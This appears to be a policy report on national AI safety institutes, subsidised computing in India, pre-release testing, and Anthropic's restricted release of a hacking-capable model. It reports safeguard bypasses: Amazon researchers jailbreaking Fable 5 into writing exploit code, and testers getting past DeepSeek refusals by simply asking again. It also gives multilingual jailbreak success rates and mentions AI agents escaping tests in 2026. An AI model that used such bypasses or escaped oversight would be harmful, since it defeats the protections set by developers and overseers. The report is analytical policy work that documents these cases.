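All these figures are planned amounts, and the government has been slow to spend the money. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the mission's budget for 2025–26 fell from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore during the year. By 9 February 2026, IndiaAI, the government unit that runs the mission, had received only ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the mission's total budget. The government has not published spending for each part of the mission, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety money has reached anyone.

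Other parts of the mission have produced more. By February 2026 its data platform, AIKosh, offered 7,541 datasets and 273 models, according to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). The government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models by August. It had also awarded 686 student fellowships by July, though it plans to support 13,500 students.

### How subsidised computing reaches a user

The mission does not mainly buy chips. It pays part of the bill when approved users rent them from private companies:

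1. Cloud companies bid to supply time on particular chips, and the lowest bids set the hourly prices.
2. A start-up, small firm, researcher, student or public body applies to IndiaAI with a project.
3. IndiaAI approves the project, and a cloud company provides the chips.
4. The user pays about 60% of the price and the mission pays the rest.

The lowest bid in May 2025 for the H100, a chip that developers use to train large models, was ₹153 an hour. A user who covers 60% of that pays ₹92, about a dollar, which matches the price that Lokmat Times (2025) reported from a minister's answer in parliament. At that rate, a small team could run eight of these chips for 100 hours for about ₹74,000.

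Officials usually advertise a lower figure of ₹65 an hour, but that average includes weaker chips. Competition lowers the price more than the subsidy does. Before any subsidy, the average bid was ₹115.85 an hour, compared with a world price of about ₹259, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*.

The government first aimed for 10,000 chips and had signed up 38,231 by March 2026. Of the first 190 projects, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and other small firms, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August there were 237 projects with 9.3 million approved hours of chip time, equivalent to about 1,060 chips running for a year. That total cannot include every award, because Sarvam's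 4,096 chips for six months would alone come to nearly 18 million hours.

Many of the chips seem to be idle. The Economic Times reported that companies had committed 33,099 chips to the scheme, but that IndiaAI had assigned only 12,638 to projects and users were running 7,418. In October 2026, Business Standard reported in *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* that the suppliers were likely to look for customers abroad. So a shortage of chips no longer keeps most Indian developers out of the scheme. Takshashila had warned in 2025 that the scheme's eligibility rules would leave machines underused.

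Cheap chips mainly help people who build AI. A clinic would gain more from Bhashini, a separate government platform that translates text and speech in more than 36 languages. It had 1.2 million downloads by early 2026, equivalent to less than 0.1% of India's population, though it may reach more people through the public services that use it.

### Does India have a safety institute?

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for the mission, announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre passes work to universities, companies and other partners. The institute comes under the Safe and Trusted AI part of the mission, so its first funding comes from that part's ₹20 crore.

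IndiaAI invited partners to apply that May. Each partner would set up a "cell" to do the research the centre assigned. The institute's tasks are to develop Indian tools and benchmarks, write guidelines suited to India, train people, and prepare the country for more advanced AI.

Official statements disagree about whether India's institute exists. The 2025 invitation to partners said that it "has been established", and in March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. But ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reports that in July a minister told parliament it "is being established". Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that on 7 October the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, spoke of the institute's "formal constitution" as still to come. The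 later statements are more credible because they come from the people setting it up, who were admitting to a delay. India therefore has a mandate, a budget line and some research projects, but not yet a formally constituted institute. This is why Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), an opinion article of 1 October, could still call for one.

The government chose 13 projects over two rounds. The eight from the first round cover subjects such as reducing bias, protecting privacy and making a model forget something it has learned. In the second round, according to Tech Observer, it chose five from over 400 proposals, including work on detecting deepfakes and testing the security of generative AI. These grants may produce useful tools, but testing a frontier model before release would also require permanent staff and agreements with the developer.

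The hub-and-spoke design has advantages in a country with good universities and little money for AI safety. The centre can use experts who would never take a civil service job, and a professor with a secure post may be franker than an official. But a network of grant-holders is poorly suited to responding to an emergency or handling secret information about weapons. Companies, including start-ups, may also become partners, so the centre would have to prevent any of them from helping to test its own product or a rival's.

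The ministry's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, propose a larger role for the institute. They recommend that a group of officials coordinate policy, a committee of experts advise the group, and the safety institute provide research, tests and draft standards. The institute would have no power over companies. The guidelines advise against a separate AI law for now and leave enforcement to existing regulators.

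One of the seven principles in the Indian guidelines is "innovation over restraint", which means favouring responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal. Britain's bank regulator has a similar tie-breaking rule, but it also has a primary duty to keep banks safe. The Indian guidelines include safety among the seven principles but don't rank it above innovation.

The institute would also have a conflict of interest, because IndiaAI, which is setting it up, awards the subsidies to Indian developers. Sarvam's subsidy is reportedly debt that could convert into a government stake of 1–2% in the company. If it converted, the ministry would own part of a company whose model its own institute ought to test. But the government could make testing a condition of the subsidies, which gives it leverage over these developers that Britain lacks over American ones.

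Ministers have begun to consider rules. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised that a consultation paper on regulating AI, covering safety, deepfakes and harm to users, would appear within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The consultation paper had not appeared by 6 December. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that the ministry blamed the pace of change in advanced models for the delay.

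### Is lack of access itself a harm?

Indian officials argue that a lack of access to AI is itself a safety problem. A patient whose infection is missed because a village clinic has no AI is as badly off as one whom a faulty model misdiagnosed, but nobody investigates the first case because no product failed.

A second version of the argument is about power. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, told a United Nations meeting in July 2026 that developing countries must close their "capacity gaps" before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI. A country without chips or engineers cannot check what foreign companies tell it about their models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) say India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI, so its more immediate concern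 is wider adoption and its consequences.

Many Indians also object to importing other countries' rules. After President Trump and American companies signed their voluntary safety pact in September 2026, industry experts urged India to design a framework for its own languages, its scale and its many firms that build applications on other companies' models. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) notes that the experts disagreed about whether voluntary promises would be enough. Shrivastava similarly said that the United States and China should not settle the rules by themselves.

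Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur, is right that developers mostly rely on foreign AI safety tests. A model can pass those and still fail in ways that matter in India. Vatsa also complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark, which is too strong if bias tests count. In 2024 a team led from IIT Bombay published IndiBias, which tests models for prejudices common in India, including those about caste.

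These arguments support a local institute at least as well as they support rapid adoption. Suppose a medical assistant corrects 40 wrong diagnoses in every 1,000 patients and introduces 10 new errors. Delaying it would mean 30 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. But suppose a tenth of patients speak a language in which it corrects only 20 errors per 1,000 patients and introduces 40. National figures would still show a gain of 25 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients, so only a test in that language would reveal that its speakers were worse off with the assistant.

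The people in the smaller group are also likely to be poorer and to live further from a second doctor. *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Nirmala Sitharaman, India's finance minister, has warned that AI could enable cyber-attacks, fraud and manipulation. Fraud may also do more harm to people who have just started to use the internet, since they may find a cloned voice harder to recognise and a theft harder to recover from. India requires online platforms to act promptly against deepfakes, but a victim may have sent the money before they do.

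Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who chaired the government committee that drafted the 2025 guidelines, supports more testing. After AI agents escaped from several companies' tests in summer 2026, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) called for independent checks of AI systems and different levels of access to them. Countries that do not build frontier models can still be attacked with them.

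The strongest objection to testing is that it causes delay. The delay would be serious if every small application had to wait for a central institute, but the objection is weaker for a few widely used systems. For example, the government could introduce a medical assistant in public clinics in one district while testers checked it in the languages of other districts. Cost is a poor objection in India, because ten times the present safety allocation would take only 2% of the mission's budget and the tests could run on the idle chips.

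### What the Delhi summit agreed

India hosted the fourth global AI summit, the first in a developing country, from 16 to 21 February 2026. Vaishnaw had promised a special focus on safety, according to The Mainstream, but the name "AI Impact Summit" and most of the results concerned the use of AI.

Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. On access, it drew attention to a charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI, which encourages countries to make computing power, data and models more affordable. It also supported a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries could copy. Both are voluntary, and neither commits rich countries to funding computing power in poor ones.

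The declaration recognised the importance of secure and trustworthy AI and mentioned voluntary measures by industry. It supported the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practice. It set no limit on dangerous abilities and did not require companies to let anyone test their models.

In Delhi, leading AI companies promised to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use AI and to improve tests of their models in more languages and local settings. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies had instead promised to define risks so severe that they would not release a model. The Delhi promises deal with harms that far more users are likely to encounter and respond directly to the Indian complaint about missing benchmarks. But the companies will run the tests themselves, and India has no institute ready to check the results.

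Governments with very different views of regulation agreed to the Delhi declaration, partly because it required little of them and left out almost everything on which they disagreed. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris.

### China's safety and development association

The Chinese government has set unusually ambitious targets for AI use. Under its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, it aims for uptake of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

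The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. No single ministry runs it, whereas a British minister is responsible for the AI Security Institute. However, several members belong to the state, and the association could hardly represent China abroad without official approval. It cannot block a model, and it is not a member of the international network.

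Researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded in 2025 that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions. It has brought Chinese and foreign scientists together, including at Shanghai's World AI Conference that July. Its members run their own tests, so it could become a way for them to share methods, but it is not a central testing laboratory.

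The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, holds the power to stop a product. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and register the service first. This is a stronger check before release than British or American law requires. But much of the standard for these assessments covers banned political content, along with discrimination, privacy and other harms, so passing one is weak evidence that a model cannot help somebody make a weapon. The rules also combine user protection with censorship, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the regulator blocked a service because it was dangerous or politically inconvenient.

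### Kenya's place in the network

Kenya is the only African member of the international network and has announced no details of a safety institute of its own. Its digital economy ministry leads AI policy and published a national strategy in March 2025. The strategy focuses on infrastructure, data and local research, but also covers ethics and governance.

Kenya has mostly contributed to the network by taking part in joint tests, including one in 2025 that covered Swahili. Testing in Swahili requires people who can judge whether an answer sounds natural or like a clumsy translation, and whether it is harmful. Kenya can supply them more easily than Britain or Japan can. At the Delhi summit, Kenya co-led the working group on access to AI resources with India and Egypt.

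Kenya's seat in the network gives it a say in which languages and risks the members study, and early access to their methods. But Kenya has no permanent team, so it depends on other members to design most of the tests and to persuade companies to cooperate. India, by contrast, has the universities and chips to run a serious testing programme, but is outside the network in which members compare their methods.

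## Who decides who may use the most capable models?

The company that develops a model normally decides who may use it. An AI safety institute may test the model first and advise the company, but outside the EU it cannot make the company cooperate. In 2026 Anthropic kept one model from the public because of its hacking ability, and the US government later made the company withdraw two others. Governments that had no say in either decision spent months asking for access.

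### How pre-release testing works

The British and American institutes test models before release in roughly the same way:

1. The company and the institute make a voluntary agreement to test models and share information.
2. The company gives the testers early access. It often supplies a version with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model could do for somebody who got past them.
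3. The testers measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and try to break the safeguards that ordinary users would meet.
4. The testers tell the company what they found. They may also brief other parts of government or publish a summary.
5. The company decides whether to fix anything, delay the release, limit it to certain users or go ahead.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that in the United States, experts from other agencies can take part in tests, some of which can happen on classified systems.

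The institutes and their governments have very different powers to intervene:

| Body | Can it demand access to a model? | Can it demand changes or stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | No | No |
| The American testing office | No | No, but the Commerce Department has used export controls to stop a company from supplying models |
| The EU's AI Office | Yes, since August 2026 | The Commission can order changes, restrict a model or withdraw it |

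The EU's powers mostly apply once a company offers a model in Europe, so they do not guarantee a test before release.

In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said he would consider a law requiring testing before release if voluntary access stopped working. ITPro's *Reports* also quotes him as calling Britain's early access "really, really unique", since only the United States had the same. A few weeks later the White House interrupted Britain's access for 17 days.

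### From two agreements to an undisclosed framework

The American office signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It later renegotiated both to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies had still not released.

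On 2 June President Trump signed an order that asked developers to give the government early access to frontier models. *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (The News International, 2026) describes talks that followed on benchmarks, timetables and who could have access. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework, which covers models' ability to hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start.

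Officials have a good reason to keep test questions secret, because developers could train their models on them. Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify, because developers and their customers then cannot tell which results would lead officials to ask for a restricted release, in which a company gives a model only to chosen users.

The voluntary pact that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Two years after the first agreements, the companies had made many more promises, but American testers still needed their consent.

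### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the model to find similar flaws, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that would reliably prevent this.

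Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and repair flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

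*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two ways the British institute, AISI, tested the model's hacking. In "capture the flag" tasks, a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

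The model failed a second simulation, of industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The simulated networks had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Its tests still independently supported Anthropic's reason for holding the model back. They did not address which organisations should receive it, and Anthropic made that choice without giving the British government any formal say.

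### How Washington took over part of the decision

In the spring, the White House blocked a proposal by Anthropic to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. Officials worried about misuse and thought the secure facilities and monitoring needed for a wider group did not exist yet. The National Security Agency was already using the model at the time.

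By June the government had become more willing to allow wider access. On 2 June Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public could use Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked hacking and sensitive questions about biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners.

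Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what led to the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. If that is right, the order deprived the public of a useful model without hindering attackers much. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the claim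 is specific enough for others to check.

To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment". The office that tests models had examined the safeguards, but the commerce secretary approved the release.

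### What those left out said

Euro-area finance ministers discussed Mythos on 4 May, when none of their governments had access to it. Germany's central bank had already urged the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not realistically test their defences against an attacker who had the model unless they had it too. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the launch partners.

Members of the European Parliament objected more to the EU's dependence on others. Sandro Gozi said that Europe could not rely on private companies or foreign decisions to understand its own weaknesses (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). The Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* reports that any EU access would probably have needed American approval.

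India was in a similar position. cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) reports that no Indian company was thought to be in the first group, and that finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman said officials were talking to Washington, Anthropic and organisations already testing the model. Nasscom, India's technology industry body, asked to join the scheme, according to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*.

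Some European officials were calmer. Switzerland's financial regulator warned that immediate, broad access could endanger banks, because the model might find more flaws than their security teams could handle. Hans de Vries, formerly on the management board of the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, told a parliamentary hearing that firms were already repairing flaws with less sophisticated models. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* also reports that six of the 27 member states had not yet put the EU's main cyber security directive into national law, so Europe had work to do that did not require Mythos.

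ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic's chosen partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The EU had gained its powers to demand access a month earlier, but its spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026), so it is unclear how much the powers helped.

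Britain did better than its neighbours because its AI institute was respected for testing models. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that the institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was still "an unknown quantity". A good institute can therefore get a country early warning of a model's abilities, but the British institute's access to a model does not automatically give British banks and hospitals access too.

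### Other schemes for vetted users

Anthropic was not alone in giving stronger models to chosen users:

| Scheme | Who gets access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, from April 2026 | About 50 organisations at first, with about 150 more from June | Anthropic, subject to American objections |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in Europe, from May | The EU's AI Office, governments and businesses | OpenAI |
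| First release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in June | A small set of approved customers | OpenAI, after a request from the American government |
| Anthropic's expanded Cyber Verification Program, from October | Security professionals who qualify, in three tiers | Anthropic, which considers applications |

OpenAI offered its model to the EU while Anthropic was still negotiating. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer also helped OpenAI commercially by letting it present itself as the more helpful supplier. Competition between developers can widen access without any regulator, but a company trying to win over a government might share a model too freely.

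The October programme is fairer than access by invitation because a small security firm can apply for the tier that suits its work. Approved users get models with fewer blocks on security tasks. Anthropic still sets the conditions and judges the applications. The programme covers only security work, so it would not help a clinic whose question about an infection triggered the biology safeguards.

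### Who benefits from a head start?

The argument for restricted release is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can use equally capable models to find them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company expected many other developers to have models as capable within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. An attacker who got such a model on the same day as defenders would need to find only one flaw they had not yet repaired.

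People outside the scheme benefit too. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in its Firefox browser after one pass with Mythos Preview, which made anybody who updated Firefox safer. A hospital that runs common software gets such repairs for free when it installs the updates. But nobody outside the hospital will look for flaws in its custom-built booking system.

This is why restricting access favours large organisations. Their software is widely used, so they qualify for access, and they can afford security staff to act on the results. Anthropic chose partners partly by how many people an attack could affect, usually more than 100 million. That rule protects the most people per partner, but it leaves out nearly all of small countries' own systems, because an attack on them would affect too few people.

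Access restrictions can also fail, as when unauthorised users reached Mythos through private channels soon after its launch. The Next Web described the breach as small, but a scheme with 200 members has more accounts to steal than one with 50.

### How far behind are the open models?

The head start lasts until attackers can get a comparable model without safeguards. Open-weight models are the obvious route, because anybody can download one and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, the British AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

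The institute used two kinds of test to compare two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. For each open model, it looked for the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

One test had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest level had 18 tasks that a person with some technical background could do, and the hardest had 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of four months. The gap for DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months.

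The other was the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had completed. Each model generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. The institute considers this weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations. A model with the hacking skills might also get stuck because it plans badly over a long task.

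The American office also found in its own tests that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. The British institute thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warned that the gap might not hold for Mythos Preview, which was a much larger advance than earlier models. This caution was justified, because when the two institutes later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder.

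### What a few months are worth

The length of the delay matters because it gives owners time to repair vulnerable systems. Suppose they repair about 28% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, so that the share repaired after t months is 1 − e^(−t/3). Owners will have repaired 74% of the systems if attackers get a comparable model after four months, and 90% if attackers get it after seven.

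Restricting the model for the extra three months cuts the share of systems still exposed from 26% to 10%. But this protects only another 17% of all systems, compared with 74% in the first four months, and the public goes without the model for almost twice as long. Each further month of restriction protects fewer systems, which is an argument for setting an end date.

The numbers are invented, and small changes to the assumptions alter them a lot:

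| Assumption | Safe after a 4-month delay | Safe after a 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts repairs at once | 74% | 90% |
| Owners get access three months late, as ENISA did | 28% | 74% |
| Owners start at once but take four times as long | 28% | 44% |
| A tenth of systems never get repaired | 66% | 81% |

A country that gets access to a model three months late loses most of a four-month head start, and a hospital with one overworked technician loses about as much even with access from the first day. Anthropic wrote in June that the main difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them, so money for repairs might protect more small organisations than access to the model would.

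The example also treats all systems as equally important, though an attack on a power grid does more harm than one on a shop. It assumes that attackers learn nothing in the meantime, but they can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes and attack anyone who has not installed it. And it leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding.

### The dispute over open models

Keeping strong models closed would also sacrifice some benefits. As AISI notes, users can adapt an open-weight model to a particular task and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Some safety research, including part of the institute's own, needs access to a model's trained parameters.

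Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. In the British institute's tests, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run, so they may not need the best model.

The same prices help legitimate users. A clinic can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so patients' records never leave the building. No company or government can switch that model off, whereas Fable 5's users lost access in June.

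Openness has a drawback that better rules cannot fully remove later. A developer can correct a closed model's safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did within hours. None of these measures works on copies that people have already downloaded. When the British institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals simply by asking again.

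A reasonable compromise would be to judge an open model by what it can do that models already available for download can't. Releasing one that is no better at hacking would help researchers and small firms a good deal while giving attackers little. Releasing the first open model as capable as Mythos would be a much bigger decision, and nobody could reverse it. An institute could compare a new model with existing ones before release, if the developer let it. But the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and have no pre-release agreement with the British or American institutes, which have tested the Chinese models after release.

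### Can an institute judge companies it depends on?

Companies supply the institutes with early models, versions without safeguards, and staff to explain them. In June 2026 Anthropic also promised American testers computing power and technical staff to work beside them. The British institute mentions "priority access to top models" when recruiting, along with its senior staff who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind (AISI). An institute that lost its access would find it harder to do its job and to hire.

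Regulatory capture could happen without anyone falsifying a result. Testers might soften their wording, leave a doubtful finding out of the public summary, or postpone a test that would annoy a company.

Companies also benefit from this dependence. In June, Anthropic told its customers that American government researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That may well be true, but the public learned of it from a line in the company's announcement, without the method or results needed to judge it.

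The British policy writer oliritchie complains in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that even the British institute's report on Mythos Preview emphasised the model's abilities as much as its risks. This is weak evidence of capture, because the ability that a hacking test measures is itself the risk. The institute has also published embarrassing findings about its partners, including Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. Evaluations that no outsider has seen are harder to judge.

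oliritchie's remedy is a separate regulator for the most powerful models, with strict limits on what the institute may tell it. Companies could then stay frank with the testers, while somebody else had the power to act. The cost is that the regulator might not learn about a danger its colleagues had already found, and would have to repeat expensive tests or rely on the companies' own. Looser limits would solve that problem and bring back the companies' reason to be guarded. An exception for a short, published list of severe dangers would be a sensible middle course.

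Another remedy is to publish more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions. An institute could commit in advance to publishing a summary of every completed evaluation by a set date, whether or not the results were favorable to the company. It would have to withhold details that would help an attacker. Some companies might also refuse to take part while testing is voluntary. A legal right of access would prevent them from refusing, though they might then share only what the law required.

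Neither remedy settles who should receive a restricted model. oliritchie wants a regulator answerable to Parliament to decide, and Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. A public body would be slower than a company, which matters when the head start is only a few months. It would also have to answer to somebody, which would affect who gets access. A British regulator could give British hospitals access but would have no reason to include Indian ones, and an American regulator could exclude both.

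Published rules would be an easier start. A developer could state what an organisation must do to qualify, answer applications by a deadline, give reasons for refusals and let an outside panel hear appeals. It could also reserve places for small organisations and poorer countries, and pay for help with repairs. The institutes could check whether applicants can keep the model secure, since many governments already trust them to make similar judgments about models.

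## Whose risks do the institutes test for?

When the British institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, it measured the model's ability to hack. Few people attempt hacking, but it could harm almost anybody. Most AI users are more likely to encounter ordinary problems, such as a chatbot that gives them wrong medical advice, leaks their private information, discriminates by caste or sex, or barely works in their language.

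AI safety institutes mostly test for severe risks, meaning loss of control over AI and help with weapons or cyber-attacks. Everyday harms such as bias, bad advice and exclusion get less attention, though the balance differs between countries.

### What each institute tests for

In 2023 the British government listed effects on society, including biased answers, among the subjects its institute would test. But the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) describes tests in April 2024 on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and systems that act on their own. The institute's published testing therefore already concentrated on severe risks ten months before it dropped bias as a test subject and changed its name.

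| Country | Severe risks | Everyday harms |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | Political persuasion and emotional reliance on chatbots, but not bias |
| United States | Hacking, sensitive biology, weaknesses in foreign models | Hidden instructions that hijack an assistant |
| France | National security risks | Performance and reliability |
| Japan | Tests of the most capable models planned | Test questions and guides for firms |
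| Singapore | Mainly research | Made-up information, leaks of private data, failures in several languages |
| India | No tests yet | Research grants on bias, privacy and deepfakes |

Some risks threaten both individuals and the country as a whole. Fraud usually harms one person at a time, but AI could make it common enough to be a national problem. The international network has concentrated its joint tests on risks of this kind.

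### The network's test in ten languages

The network began by testing models' abilities. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model on a benchmark in 14 languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They mainly wanted to practise testing together.

The next exercise, which ran until about February 2025, was about safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members of the network tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The full English set had 699 prompts on violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards or instructions. Bias and wrong advice were not among the categories.

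The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine other languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the prompts through both models. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, then people from the institutes judged the same things. Where the human and the third model disagreed, the institutes used the human judgment.

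On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages did slightly worse than English, and all stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. Vij and colleagues give most scores for individual languages only in charts, but the reviewers reported these results:

| Language | What reviewers found | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Jailbreaks worked 63.7% of the time on one model and 33% on the other, against 26.3% and 23% in English | 18.9% |
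| Telugu | Many nonsensical answers; one model replied in English over 75% of the time | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | The models handled 65% and 67% of jailbreaks acceptably | 10.6% |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 cases, only the English answer was acceptable | 8.9% |
| French | Within about 1 point of English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks | 8.3% |
| Korean | At least one model handled only about half of jailbreaks acceptably | 6.7% |
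| Kiswahili | The two models' scores differed by up to 31 points in some categories | 5% or less |
| Malay | Models sometimes gave a warning and then helped anyway | 5% or less |
| Cantonese | Bad answers were about as common as in English, but models mostly replied in English or Mandarin | 5% or less |

English, the tenth language, did not always have the strongest safeguards. Its privacy safeguards were about 8% weaker than those of the best other language on one model and 14% weaker on the other.

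The measured differences between languages are only rough. Singapore based its results on one run per language, several languages had a single reviewer, and the Cantonese and Farsi sets had no jailbreaking prompts. Both models are now old, so the exercise is a better guide to how to test than to how safe current chatbots are.

### What happened when the models could act

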